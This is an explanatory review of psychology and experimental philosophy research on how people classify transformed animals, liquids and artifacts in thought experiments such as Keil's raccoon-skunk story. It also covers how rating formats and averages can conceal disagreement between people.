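# How people apply everyday concepts to strange transformations and thought experiments

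## What do these experiments ask, and how are the answers measured?

People usually have no trouble sorting the world with everyday concepts such as *skunk*, *water*, *boat* and *same person*. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how people apply such concepts to strange cases, such as an animal whose whole appearance changes, a familiar-looking liquid that turns out to have an unfamiliar chemistry, or a ship that loses its planks one by one. Experimental philosophers, who collect answers from ordinary people instead of relying on their own, later began doing the same work. They usually give participants a vignette, which is a short invented story, and ask them all the same question about it.

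One of the best-known vignettes comes from a 1989 book by the psychologist Frank Keil. JoVE's *Categories and Inductive Inferences*, a filmed demonstration of his method, gives a version for children of five, seven and nine. Doctors take a raccoon, shave away some of its fur, dye the rest black and bleach one white stripe down its back. They also put a sack of "super smelly stuff" into its body. The child sees a picture of the result and hears the question: "After the operation, was this a skunk or a raccoon?" (Older children increasingly answer "raccoon".)

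The experimenter asks what sounds like a question about biology to find out what the child thinks makes something a skunk. The child can't examine the animal, and the story contains all the available facts, so anything the child adds in answering has to come from the child's own idea of a skunk.

### Kinds, surfaces and hidden structure

In this literature, a concept is the mental representation a person uses to sort things, and its extension is the set of things it applies to. The raccoon question is whether one odd animal falls within the extension of *skunk*. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes concepts from kinds, the groupings in the world that concepts are supposed to capture. A vignette study measures only people's concepts, so even if a thousand people called the animal a raccoon, that wouldn't establish that it is one.

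A natural kind, such as tigers or gold, is a category that people take to exist in nature regardless of what anyone thinks of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) contrasts zinc with "culinary vegetables", a grouping that is far from arbitrary but reflects the interests of cooks. An artifact is a thing that people make for a purpose, such as a boat or a coffeepot. Experimenters often test natural kinds and artifacts side by side. In the JoVE protocol, the same doctors cut the handle and spout off a coffeepot, make a window in it and fill it with bird food. The child then has to say whether it is now a coffeepot or a birdfeeder.

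Most of the vignettes contrast a thing's superficial properties, which are easy to observe, with its deeper properties, the hidden structure that causes them. Being clear and drinkable is a superficial property of water, while being H2O is a deeper one. For the raccoon, the stripe and the smell are superficial, and whatever made it grow into a raccoon is deeper. The implanted sack doesn't fit this distinction neatly, because it is hidden and causes the smell, yet most readers will count it as part of the disguise.

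The review *Necessity and Natural Categories* (Rips, 2001) describes two kinds of story that Keil used. In a transformation case, a thing of one kind is altered until it resembles another. For example, a doctor gives a horse a zebra's stripes and taste for wild grasses. Kelemen and Carey (2007) mention a version in which a mistaken injection of a mystery chemical produces skunk-like features. In a discovery case, the thing itself doesn't change. Scientists find that an animal everybody took for a horse has the inner parts of a cow, as well as cow parents and cow offspring. A participant can say that the altered horse used to be a horse and has become a zebra, but a similar answer makes no sense in the discovery case, because the animal either was a cow all along or never was one.

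The questions so far are about what kind of thing something is. Others are about which thing it is, or its numerical identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* reports the usual definition of numerical identity as the relation each thing bears to itself and to no other. Two copies of a novel may be alike in every respect and still be two things. In English, "the same" covers both similarity and identity, and *Not the same same* (2022) points out that a question about whether someone is "the same person" can mean either. When people say a man came home from a war "a different person", they mean that he changed, not that somebody else replaced him. Rips separates the questions further with an imaginary lion called Leigh. After some drastic change, one can ask whether Leigh is still a lion, still the same lion, and still Leigh, and it is an open question which of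 these distinctions people make. The question in the raccoon story is only about kind, so a child could answer "skunk" and still insist that this is the very animal the doctors started with.

### Why invent such cases, and why test them?

It is hard to tell from ordinary examples which properties a concept depends on, because the properties usually occur together. The clear, drinkable liquid in the tap is also H2O, and animals that look like skunks generally had skunks for parents. To find out which property matters, researchers need a case that has one without the other, and often that case has to be fictional.

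Philosophers have long told such stories. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) cite Plutarch, who asked whether the ship of Theseus was still the same ship once new planks had replaced all the old ones. In the 1970s Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke used invented cases to argue against the view that a word like "water" applies to whatever has the right surface properties. The most famous is Putnam's Twin Earth, which has a liquid that resembles water but isn't water. In these arguments, the philosopher gives a verdict on the case and expects readers to agree. Whether they do is an empirical question, but for some years hardly anyone tested it.

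Psychologists used the cases in a different dispute, over the leading theories of concepts in the 1970s, which rested on similarity. In Eleanor Rosch's version, as Rips explains it, an animal counts as a lion to the extent that it has the properties common among lions and lacks those common among rival categories, such as cougars. Other theories compared a new item with a mental average of the category, or with remembered examples of it. Rips objects that these theories leave out what people believe *would* be true of a category's members. Suppose a survey shows that things in offices weighing between 40 and 50 pounds are mostly beige and rectangular. Nobody concludes from this that Calvin would be beige if he weighed 45 pounds and walked into an office. But people do think he would be tawny if he were a lion, and a tally of typical properties doesn't capture this difference.

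The raccoon story tests similarity theories because, after the operation, the animal is far more similar to a skunk than to a raccoon. If overall similarity decides category membership, people should call it a skunk. Rips accepts the objection that people who meet a black-and-white animal at dusk don't ask about its parents, which limits what any result can show. Stories like Keil's reveal what people think settles the matter when they stop to consider it, but little about how people recognize things quickly by sight.

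### What the answer format lets people say

The simplest format is a forced choice, such as whether an animal is a skunk or a raccoon. Everyone has to pick one, which makes the results easy to report as percentages but loses mixed answers. When a child in the JoVE protocol says "It's both" or calls the animal a "skuncoon", the experimenter asks the child to choose skunk or raccoon. The experimenter also asks why, which recovers some of the lost information. Two coders then score the replies from 1 (the child goes along with the change) to 3 (the child resists it), with 2 for the undecided. Published averages of these scores need careful reading, since an average of 2 may come from children who could not decide or from children who decided in opposite directions.

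A forced choice can create disagreement where there was little before. *SeedBERT* (2022) reports an example from a different task, in which people labelled the emotions in video clips. The labellers agreed fairly well when they could mark every emotion present, but much less when they had to name the main one. For one clip, all five marked happiness together with anger or disgust. When they had to pick the main emotion, two chose happiness, two chose anger and one chose disgust.

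Answers to yes-or-no questions may reflect a limited vocabulary. Rips considers whether young children agree that a dog without its fur is "still a dog" only because they lack a better word for it. He is not fully convinced, because the same children say "no" about a dog without its insides, and they have no better word for that either.

Researchers who want more than a yes or a no often use an agreement scale, commonly running from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Answers near the middle of the scale can be ambiguous. In one experiment that Rips discusses, adults rated a zebra as "sort of a horse", which could mean that they thought it was partly a horse or that they were unsure whether zebras are horses. *Middle alternatives revisited*, a study of British survey answers from 2008, measured a related ambiguity by asking people who had chosen "neither agree nor disagree" or its equivalent what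 they had meant. On three topics (the European Commission, nanotechnology and genetically modified food), only 16%, 13% and 25% said they held an opinion in the middle. Most had no opinion. The study used obscure topics on purpose, so the share with no opinion is probably lower among people who have just read a story about a raccoon. Removing the midpoint doesn't solve the problem, because it forces people with a truly neutral view to take a side.

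Very different sets of answers can have the same average. Suppose 100 people read the raccoon story and rate the statement "This animal is a skunk" from 1 to 7, and their mean answer is 4. All 100 might be unsure and answer 4. Or 50 might be certain that the animal is not a skunk and answer 1, while the other 50 are certain that it is and answer 7. Or all 100 might think the animal is a skunk in one sense but not in another, and answer 4 as a compromise. The table shows how each of these imaginary groups might respond under three formats.

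| Invented group of 100 | One 7-point rating | Forced choice | Separate ratings of "in a sense it is a skunk" and "in a sense it is not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unsure | Everyone answers 4 | Near 50–50, by guessing | Everyone answers 4 and 4 |
| Half sure it is, half sure it isn't | 50 answer 1, 50 answer 7 | 50–50 | Half answer 7 and 1, half answer 1 and 7 |
| All drawn both ways | Everyone answers 4 | Possibly 50–50, depending on which sense comes to mind | Everyone answers 7 and 7 |

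The forced choice might not separate these groups at all. The single rating can distinguish the divided group from the others, but only if we look at individual answers, not just the mean. Only the pair of ratings can separate all three groups, and it too requires looking at individual answers, because the unsure group and the divided group would both average 4 on each rating.

Averages of real ratings can also hide disagreement. In *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings*, Knupleš, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde (2023) examined the individual answers behind a large set of ratings of how concrete English words are, on a scale from 1 to 5. "Discussion" and "definition" both average about 3. For "discussion", 48% of raters chose 3. For "definition", 32% chose 1, another 32% chose 5, and only 14% chose 3.

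There is a simple way to put a number on the difference. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, divide a scale into a low, a middle and a high part and compute an "opposition index" from the share of answers in each:

index = 2 × (the smaller of the low and high shares) × (1 − the middle share)

The index is 1 when half the answers lie at each end, and 0 when either end has none. In the invented example, the unsure group scores 0 and the divided group scores 1. Counting the two lowest points as low and the two highest as high gives about 0.74 for "definition" and about 0.23 for "discussion". However, the index doesn't distinguish the unsure group from the group drawn both ways, because both answer 4.

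That requires a different answer format. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe let some participants choose among three statements about the Twin Earth liquid: it is water, it is not water, or there is a sense in which it is water and also a sense in which it is not truly water at all. Other participants rated the two halves of the last statement separately, as in the right-hand column of the table. The researchers had reason to suspect that a simple scale missed part of what people thought, because an earlier study by Corcoran had found average ratings near the middle even though individual answers clustered at both ends.

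This format has its own weakness, because a cautious person may agree to almost anything phrased as "There's a sense in which." Tobia and colleagues therefore gave a comparison group a liquid that had neither the look nor the chemistry of water. People who merely like to hedge should choose the double statement for that liquid too, so the relevant measure is how much more often people choose it when the liquid looks like water.

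### Convergence, split and shift

Experiments of this type tend to end in one of three ways. One is convergence, in which a large majority gives the same answer. There is no agreed percentage that counts as convergence, and statistical significance is a poor guide. If 65 of 100 people say "raccoon", the result is statistically significant, since coin tosses would produce a split this uneven less than once in 200 tries, but 35 people still said "skunk".

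In a split, people give different answers, and each person may be confident. A split doesn't necessarily mean that the population contains two types of people. *Describing Subjective Experiment Consistency by p-Value P-P Plot* (2020) points out that participants who disagree on one item may agree on the others, so two peaks in the ratings can reflect something about the item.

A shift is a change in the answers when the wording, context or moral content of the story changes. Finding one takes at least two versions of a vignette, usually randomly assigned to participants. In another invented example, 80 of 100 people say "raccoon" after reading one version and 20 of 100 say it after reading another. The answers to each version are close to convergence, but pooling them would produce an even split. If the two versions state the same facts and differ only in presentation, the change is a framing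 effect. If the second version also said that the animal's babies were skunks, a different answer would be a reasonable response to new information.

A split between people is different from conflict within a person, though the two are easy to confuse. In a conflict, one individual feels drawn to two incompatible answers. Either can occur without the other: in the table, nobody in the divided group feels torn, while everyone in the group drawn both ways does, yet its members all agree with each other. Explaining a split means looking at how the participants differ, perhaps in background or in how they understood the story, whereas a conflict that everyone shares points to something in the concept. A forced choice can make conflict look like a split, as it did with the video clips.

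A question can have an answer even when people disagree about it or one person feels pulled both ways. Friends may disagree about whether two green stones sold as jade are the same mineral, but a laboratory test can settle it, because two distinct minerals go by that name. People can also agree and be wrong, as many do when they suppose that jade is a single mineral.

The raccoon case is harder because there is no missing laboratory result that would settle it. If people disagree, some of them may be misapplying their own concept and would change their answer after more thought. Or "skunk" may have two senses, in which case the question has two answers and each participant has picked one. Or the concept may never have settled such cases, in which case there is no correct answer. A 50–50 split is consistent with all three explanations, and so is a person who cannot decide. Researchers need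 further evidence to choose between them, such as whether people keep their answer after reflection and whether those who said "skunk" agree that the animal is also a raccoon in some sense.

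## How far do people agree about everyday words to begin with?

People often disagree about what everyday words apply to, even when the thing in question hasn't been altered. When psychologists in the 1970s asked students whether a parachute is a vehicle, 52% of the answers were "yes" and 48% were "no". Disagreement of this kind makes an even split over the altered raccoon less surprising.

### Is a parachute a vehicle?

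In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave 30 college students 540 pairs of an item and a category, such as apple and fruit. The students decided whether each item belonged to its category, and repeated the task about a month later. For each pair, the researchers measured the share of answers that differed from the most common one and the share of students who changed their answer between sessions. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category.

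Both kinds of instability appeared mainly in the middle of the typicality scale. Students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, and they kept to those answers. They disagreed about bookends and often changed their minds. Verheyen, Hampton and Storms (2010), in *A probabilistic threshold model*, give the figures for three candidate vehicles:

| Item | Answered "vehicle" | Changed answer at retest |
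|---|---|---|
| Car | 100% | 0% |
| Parachute | 52% | 30% |
| Apartment | 0% | 0% |

If every student had answered the parachute question at random each time, about half would have changed their answer, whereas none would have if they had all held fixed opinions. The figure of 30% suggests that some students held settled but opposite views and others could have answered either way.

Unstable items were common in this experiment. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of the items and found that for 324 of them, about two-thirds, the share of "yes" answers lay between 5% and 95%. The lists included many borderline items, so the proportion in ordinary vocabulary is surely lower. Typicality ratings had a correlation of about 0.93 with the share of "yes" answers, but fewer students accepted whales and seals as fish than the ratings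 predicted, and more accepted tomatoes as fruit. Hampton's explanation is that people rely more on appearance when they judge typicality and more on underlying nature when they decide membership.

Verheyen and colleagues explain both kinds of instability with one formula. Each item has a position β, which reflects its similarity to the category, and each person has a threshold θ, which is high for strict people and low for lenient ones. The probability that the person accepts the item is

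P(yes) = e^(α(β − θ)) / (1 + e^(α(β − θ)))

where α controls how sharply the probability rises around the threshold. Suppose α is 1. A person whose threshold coincides with the item's position says "yes" half the time, and so has a 50% chance of switching at retest. If the item lies 2 units above the threshold, the person says "yes" 88% of the time and has a 21% chance of switching. At 4 units, the chance of switching is below 4%. People disagree with each other because their thresholds differ, and they disagree with themselves because each answer is partly a matter of chance.

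The altered raccoon shares many features with both raccoons and skunks, so on this model we should expect some disagreement about it, whatever people believe about hidden natures. A study that asks each person only once cannot separate people with settled views from those who would answer differently next month.

### How many versions of "penguin" are in circulation?

Even people who agree about what counts as a penguin may think of penguins differently. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count the different versions of such concepts. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States and gave half of them animals and half politicians. Each person got one target, such as a finch, and compared it with every pair of the nine others on the list. For example, they might be asked whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. People answered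 each of the 36 questions twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time.

The researchers then sorted people into groups according to their 36 answers. With too few groups, people who answer differently end up together. With too many, each person becomes a group of one and the grouping explains nothing. To balance the two, the researchers used a statistical model called a Chinese restaurant process, which starts by assigning a probability to every possible grouping before looking at the answers. With the setting they chose, the probability of dividing n people into k groups of sizes x₁ to xₖ is

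(x₁ − 1)! × … × (xₖ − 1)! / n!

For three people, the model assigns a probability of 1/3 to a single group and 1/6 to three separate groups, so it favours fewer groups. For 100 people, the expected number of groups is about five. The answers then shift these probabilities. A grouping becomes more probable if people in the same group answer alike, with an allowance for noise based on how often people contradicted themselves.

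With up to about 100 people per word, the model found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. A sample of this size will miss rare versions, so Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet caught. In its basic form, the method adds this amount to the number of groups observed:

((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

Here f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ the number with two. If 90 people formed ten groups, four with one member and two with two, the estimate would be about 14. Using a refined formula, the researchers estimated that the population has between roughly 5 and 50 versions of each concept.

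The number of versions of a concept matters little if nearly everyone holds the same one. The chance that two random people share a version is the sum of the squared shares of people holding each version, which is 10% for ten equally common versions but at least 64% if 80% of people hold the same one. Marti and colleagues estimate this chance at 14–70% for the animals and 13–33% for the politicians. Celeste Kidd, the study's senior author, gives a figure of around 12% for penguins in Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*.

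A second experiment produced similar counts. A thousand people answered yes-or-no questions about 105 features, such as whether a finch is smart, and the model found 6 to 11 groups for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that those who disagreed may have different ideas of gracefulness rather than of seals.

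The counts of groups could be too low or too high. Marti and colleagues think they are too low, because more questions would reveal more differences. But people answered each question twice within one experiment and may have remembered their first answer. If their real consistency is below the measured 88%, some of the differences the model found are noise, and it has counted too many groups.

Marti and colleagues report that agreement between people averages 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across words, and conclude that two random people are as likely to disagree as to agree. But on a two-option question, about half of all pairs match when the group splits evenly, and more match when it splits unevenly, so a simple matching rate of 33% is impossible. The figure is presumably on some other scale, but the group counts don't depend on it.

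### Do people know how many others agree with them?

On every question, participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as them. Their guesses stayed around two-thirds whether the true figure was near 0% or near 80%, and rose only for answers that almost everyone gave. Even when almost nobody shared their answer, most participants believed they were in the majority. Marti and colleagues describe this as a strong bias towards assuming that others share one's concepts.

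Two-thirds is a sensible guess for someone who knows only their own answer. Suppose every split, from 0–100 to 100–0, is equally likely. A person is more likely to be in the larger camp, so on average two-thirds of people will agree with them. More worryingly, people's guesses barely changed with the actual level of agreement. They had little idea which of their answers were common and which were rare, so a philosopher's confidence that everyone would call the animal a raccoon is weak evidence that they would.

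### Several senses or different concepts?

Suppose one person says there is a crane by the river and another says there isn't, because one means the bird and the other means the machine. Both know both meanings, and they would agree as soon as either explained which one they meant. Two people with different concepts would still disagree after agreeing on which meaning to use.

Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, tried to fix the sense in advance. They chose nine familiar words with largely one meaning, including "plant", "jacket" and "chess", and asked 125 people to complete sentences such as "A plant is…". Software then turned each definition into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that definitions with similar meanings point in similar directions. The researchers measured how far people shared a concept as

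sharedness = (1 + average cosine similarity) / 2

where cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Sharedness ran from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket". To give a sense of the scale, comparing people's definitions of a rose with people's definitions of a jacket would give about 0.665. People's definitions of the same word clearly resembled each other, but they still differed with the sense held fixed.

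Each person defined each word only once, so such differences might reflect only the phrasing they happened to choose that day. Durstewitz and Buehler therefore tested whether the definitions also predicted people's choices between descriptions. Participants chose whether a tall oak in a wild forest or a small potted orchid better fitted their idea of a plant, and made similar choices for the other words. The researchers predicted that people would choose the description closer to their own definition, and were right 63.0% of the time, compared with 60.6% when they used another person's definition and 50% for guessing. Most of what the definitions predicted was therefore common to everyone, but people's own definitions predicted their choices slightly better, and the difference was statistically reliable.

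It isn't always clear how many senses a word has. In *Individual differences in word senses*, 205 English speakers sorted sentences by the sense of a word, and their average agreement fell below an established threshold for acceptability. Researchers also dispute whether "water" has one sense or two.

People who share a concept can also disagree because a case is borderline. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments* (2025), Liu, Marjieh and colleagues had 253 people adjust cartoon faces to look as happy, as sad or as ambiguous as possible, then had 684 others rate the emotions. If only borderline cases caused disagreement, people should have agreed about the plainly happy faces. The ambiguous faces did produce more disagreement about whether the expression was positive or negative, but ratings of how happy a face looked varied more for the happy faces than for the ambiguous ones.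 Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that people's concepts of happiness differ. However, everyone may have agreed that the faces were happy and disagreed only about how happy they were.

### Do different ratings mean different boundaries?

The same objection applies to the penguin example. One person may think a penguin is more like a whale than an ostrich, and another may think the opposite, yet both may call the same animals penguins. Scientific American points out that no one confuses penguins with albatrosses. Vignette studies test what people apply a word to, so differences in what people associate with the word might not matter for these studies.

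*When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions* (Hampton and Passanisi, 2016) provides the strongest evidence for this objection. Students rated how typical various examples were of categories such as fish and sports, and how important various features were to those categories. Each student's ratings were fairly stable from one week to the next. If people use features to decide which examples belong, two people who agree about the features should also tend to agree about the examples, but across five samples they didn't. *Investigating Individual Differences in Concepts* (Hampton, 2020) discusses this mismatch and two further studies in which agreement about features did go with agreement about examples under certain conditions.

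*A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity* (Verheyen and Storms, 2013) analysed yes-or-no answers from 250 Belgian students about eight categories with 24 items each. The aim was to find out whether people who disagreed were applying the same criterion more or less strictly, or applying different criteria. If everyone judged sports by physical effort, a lenient person would accept both hiking and darts, a strict person would accept neither, and someone in between would accept only hiking, which takes more effort. Apart from the occasional slip, nobody would accept only darts. If a sizeable group does, its members must be using another criterion, such as whether the activity has rules.

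A single ordering of the items was enough to explain the answers for fruits, vegetables and furniture, but fish, insects, sports and tools required two orderings, and sciences required three. The students split almost evenly over sports. According to Hampton and Passanisi, one group accepted darts, chess and billiards about 80% of the time but hiking only 40%, and the other group did the reverse.

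So people draw the boundaries of some everyday categories differently, and not only because some people are stricter than others. The differences were still modest, as the two groups' orderings of the sports correlated at 0.91. These categories are also broad and were tested with many borderline items, and no comparable evidence shows that people disagree about which animals are penguins. The 12% figure measures how often two people think of penguins in the same way, not how often they agree that something is a penguin.

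The same test could be useful for the raccoon. Someone who calls it a skunk may be giving more weight to looks than to parentage, or may be more lenient about what counts as a skunk. Researchers could tell which from that person's answers about several animals altered in different ways, but not from one story.

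## Does a thing change kind when it is made to look like something else?

Most children of about ten say that Keil's altered raccoon is still a raccoon. Researchers who later used a different alteration, or asked about it differently, found much less agreement, even among adults.

### Keil's operations on animals and coffeepots

Keil told his stories to children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade. In some stories doctors operated on an animal or a plant, for example by injecting a grapefruit with sugar and dyeing it orange. In others they rebuilt an artifact, such as a tire that became a rubber shoe. Asplin (1998), in *Children's and adults' ability to generalize properties to novel objects*, estimated the average scores from Keil's graphs, on the scale from 1 (accepting the change) to 3 (resisting it):

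| Grade | Average age | Animals and plants | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 5 years 8 months | 1.75 | 1.4 |
| Second grade | 7 years 6 months | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Fourth grade | 9 years 9 months | 2.8 | 1.3 |

If nobody was undecided, an average of 2.8 means that the children rejected the change 90% of the time. The older children accepted artifact changes, such as the coffeepot becoming a birdfeeder, about as readily as the five-year-olds did, so they hadn't simply become reluctant to say that anything changes.

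Keil also varied how the animal changed, and Johnson and Carey (1998) summarize the results in *Knowledge Enrichment and Conceptual Change in Folkbiology*. Kindergartners said that surgery changed the animal's species but a costume didn't. The costume story is as hard to follow as the surgery story, so the kindergartners who distinguished them weren't just naming the animal in the last picture. Fourth graders said that neither surgery nor a costume changed the species, but they still accepted a change caused by a slow-acting injection. Adults reject even a change caused by a mistaken injection, according to Kelemen and Carey (2007) in *The Essence of Artifacts*. The evidence on younger children conflicts. Johnson and Carey cite a 1969 experiment by DeVries in which three-year-olds thought that even a costume changed an animal's species, but Asplin reports that Keil's three-year-olds did not.

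A child who says "still a raccoon" might only be repeating the first name in the story. Keil's discovery stories help to rule this out. In one, an animal that looks like a horse turns out to have a cow's insides and parents. The story first calls it a "horse", so a child who answers "cow" isn't repeating the first name. Younger children tended to answer "horse" and older ones "cow". Johnson and Carey describe the overall development as a shift from judging an animal by its looks and behavior to judging it by its origins.

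Older children also know more facts about animals, which might be enough to explain the shift. Johnson and Carey tested this idea with ten people who had Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that usually causes intellectual disability but often leaves people with a large vocabulary. They did as well as children of about ten on general knowledge about animals, but performed like six-year-olds on a set of tasks that included the costume and surgery stories. This suggests that knowing many facts about animals isn't enough. But the tasks also covered topics such as death and what it means to be alive, so the result isn't only about the stories.

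### The same stories with a stricter script

Keil's interviewers talked freely with the children. They challenged answers with questions that began "Even though", and they often told the child what kind of parents and babies the animal had. Asplin worried that this could steer children towards "still a raccoon", so she used a fixed script, read by an interviewer who didn't know the hypotheses. The participants were 15 seven-year-olds, 15 ten-year-olds and 15 adults. The interviewer asked them what the thing was now, why they thought so, and, for animals and plants, what kind of offspring it would have.

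| Age group | Familiar animals and plants | Their offspring | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven | 1.02 | 1.48 | 1.00 |
| Ten | 1.35 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| Adults | 1.78 | 2.27 | 1.00 |

Asplin's adults scored about the same as Keil's kindergartners. Assuming none of them were undecided, they said the thing was still its original kind in only about 39% of their answers. By contrast, all 45 participants agreed that all four artifacts had changed kind, including an umbrella made into a flag and a key made into a coin.

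The groups were small and Asplin replaced some of the stories, so the interview may not explain the whole gap. But she also removed every mention of altered behavior, which should have narrowed the gap by giving participants less reason to say that the animal had become something new. It is also unclear which interview is more accurate. Keil's follow-up questions may have led the children, or may have made them think harder than a single question would.

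At least eight of Asplin's participants, four of them adults, consistently said the animal had become the new kind but would have offspring of the old kind, so they evidently didn't think surgery had changed everything about it. Perhaps they heard "What kind of animal is it?" as a question about what to call it. Asplin also included unfamiliar species, such as the hoatzin, a bird that climbs trees with its wings, which the surgeons made into a goose. The scores for unfamiliar species (1.68 among adults) were nearly the same as for familiar ones, so people seem to apply a general idea about living things rather than something they know about raccoons, for example.

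### Rips's bird that became an insect

Plastic surgery changes little inside an animal, which may be why people resist the idea that it changes the animal's kind. In 1989 Lance Rips published an experiment with a more drastic change, which Hampton, Estes and Simmons describe in detail in *Metamorphosis* (2007). In the scenario, a birdlike creature comes into contact with toxic waste and begins to look and act like an insect. It later mates with one of its original kind, and their young are birdlike. Participants rated whether the creature was more similar to a bird or an insect, which of the two it was more typical of, and which it was more likely to be.

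People thought the altered creature was more like an insect but somewhat more likely to be a bird. On a scale from 1 (bird) to 10 (insect), it averaged about 7.1 for typicality and about 4.5 for what it was likely to be (estimates from Rips's graphs). The similarity ratings were almost the same as the typicality ratings. If people sorted things by similarity alone, all three ratings should have moved together.

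In a second story, birdlike creatures called sorps grow naturally, rather than by accident, into insect-like creatures called doons, whose young are sorps. Rips had people rate the sorp. Their ratings averaged about 3.2 for typicality, on the bird side of the scale, and about 5.8 for what it was likely to be, just on the insect side. Some people apparently reasoned as they would about a tadpole, which looks like a fish but counts as a frog.

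Many researchers took these results as evidence against similarity theories of concepts, but the gap depends on what people take "similar" and "typical" to mean. In an unpublished experiment by Robert Goldstone, the gap disappeared when participants had to consider all the available information in judging similarity. Charles Kalish shrank or removed it by asking how typical an animal was "biologically speaking". Rips's findings therefore count against the view that people classify things by outward similarity, but they leave open the possibility that people use a broader kind of similarity that includes insides and parentage.

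### Hampton, Estes and Simmons find several camps

Rips's average ratings for category membership, 4.5 and 5.8, are both close to 5.5, the middle of the scale. To find out whether these averages combined ratings from people who gave opposing answers, Hampton and colleagues gave each of 32 Princeton students 16 stories. In one, an animal that "looked and acted just like a hummingbird" came to look and act just like a bee, through either toxic contamination or natural development, and then had hummingbird-like offspring.

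After the accident, the average rating was again higher for typicality (8.5 out of 10) than for category membership (4.8). Twelve of the 32 students (38%) consistently said that the accident had changed the animal's kind, and the other 20 said that it hadn't. The researchers could place 26 students in one of four consistent patterns, when they would have expected no more than 12 if each answer were independent of the rest. Most students were therefore consistent in their own answers but disagreed with each other, whereas people wavered over the parachutes and bookends.

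The 20 students who agreed about the accident were divided about growing up. Nine classed both the young and the adult form with the offspring, five classed both with the adult form, and three said that the animal changed kind as it matured. The remaining three were inconsistent. Only five of the 32 students showed the full pattern that Rips had described.

Students who thought the animal was still the same kind often pointed to its offspring. One wrote, "Because [the] offspring were still walruses, genetics say it's a walrus." Those who thought it had changed kind usually cited looks and behavior, but ten of the twelve gave other reasons at least some of the time. One argued that a giraffe's behavior depends on its long neck, so an animal that had lost the neck was more likely to be a camel. Also, toxic waste, unlike dye, acts inside the body, so an animal that now moves and hunts differently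 has presumably changed internally too. A person can therefore judge that an animal has become the kind it now looks like without believing that only appearance matters.

In the first experiment, students rated typicality and category membership side by side. Hampton and colleagues suspected that this encouraged students to give different answers, since it seems odd to ask someone the same thing twice. So they ran a second experiment with 48 new students, who each answered only one kind of question. The gap between typicality and category judgments disappeared, and most people's category judgments now followed the animal's appearance and behavior.

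In the third experiment, 93 students at the University of Georgia chose between the two kinds before and after each change. Choosing twice made people more willing to say that an animal had switched kinds, although the researchers had expected it to make them less willing. The table shows how many people followed each pattern.

| Experiment | People judging category | Accident changes the kind | Accident leaves the kind unchanged |
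|---|---|---|---|
| 1: typicality and category together | 32 | 38% | 62% |
| 2: category alone | 32 | 59% | 25% |
| 3: choice before and after | 46 | 80% | 13% |
| 3: same, with no mention of offspring | 47 | 98% | 2% |

(The remaining people in each row followed no consistent pattern.)

Hampton and colleagues couldn't explain the jump to 80%. The third experiment used different students, a computer instead of paper, and a forced choice instead of a scale, and any of these might have contributed. The effect of the offspring is easier to interpret because the last two groups differed only in whether they read the sentence about offspring. With that sentence, 84% of answers gave the new kind after the change, and average confidence was 4.0 out of 5. Without it, the figures were 95% and 4.4. Hardly anyone believed that an accident can never change an animal's kind. Most of those who said the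 animal kept its old kind did so because its young were still of that kind.

The students may also have been choosing the most useful name for a creature that looked and acted just like a bee, without any view about what it really was. Hampton and colleagues doubt this because they think people would take "Is it more likely to be a squirrel or a rabbit?" as a question about what the animal is. But Asplin's eight participants called the animal by its new name while expecting it to have the old kind of babies, which suggests that the possibility deserves a direct test.

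### What makes something a boat?

Everyone agrees about the umbrella and the flag, but we can't tell from this what people think makes something a flag, because form, function and the maker's intention usually change together in these stories. For example, the doctors who turn the coffeepot into a birdfeeder give it a new shape and a new use, and intend it to be a birdfeeder.

Kelemen and Carey collect experiments in which these factors conflict. They argue that adults give the most weight to the function that the original maker had in mind. On their view, a coffee mug on a desk full of pencils is still a coffee mug, because somebody made it to hold hot drinks. The experiments include these four objects:

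| Object | Adults' answer |
|---|---|
| It has the features of an umbrella, but its maker meant it as a lampshade | A lampshade |
| Its maker meant it for making tea, but its owner waters flowers with it | A teapot |
| It has the shape of a shower cap but consists of paper | Not a shower cap |
| Its makers sell it for carrying people over water, but it is a rubber sphere with a suction cup, pulled by dolphins | Not a boat |

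People classify both the lampshade and the teapot by the maker's intention, even though the lampshade's form and the teapot's current use suggest a different kind of object. The paper shower cap fits the same account if people infer from the material that nobody made it to keep hair dry.

The dolphin-drawn sphere, from a 1992 study by Barbara Malt and Eric Johnson, is a problem for this view. The object clearly has a boat's intended function, yet people refused to call it a boat. Malt and Johnson concluded that intended function and physical form both matter and that neither always overrides the other.

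Drawing on the psychologist Paul Bloom, Kelemen and Carey reply that people use an object's form as evidence of what its maker intended. Participants know that better designs for boats exist, so they probably didn't believe that anyone would build this one to carry people over water. On this account, form influences their answer only by making them doubt the stated intention.

The reply is plausible, but unless researchers check what participants believed, it could be used to dismiss almost any counterexample to the theory. They could check by giving participants a convincing reason for the strange design, such as a ban on hulls and engines in a marine reserve, and asking whether they accepted it. If participants believed the story and still denied that the sphere was a boat, form would have to matter in its own right.

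A damaged object may no longer do what its maker intended. In a 2004 experiment by Gutheil and colleagues, four- and five-year-olds said that an envelope cut into pieces was no longer an envelope, while six- and seven-year-olds said that it still was. The younger children seem to have judged it by what it could still do, and the older ones by what its maker intended it to be.

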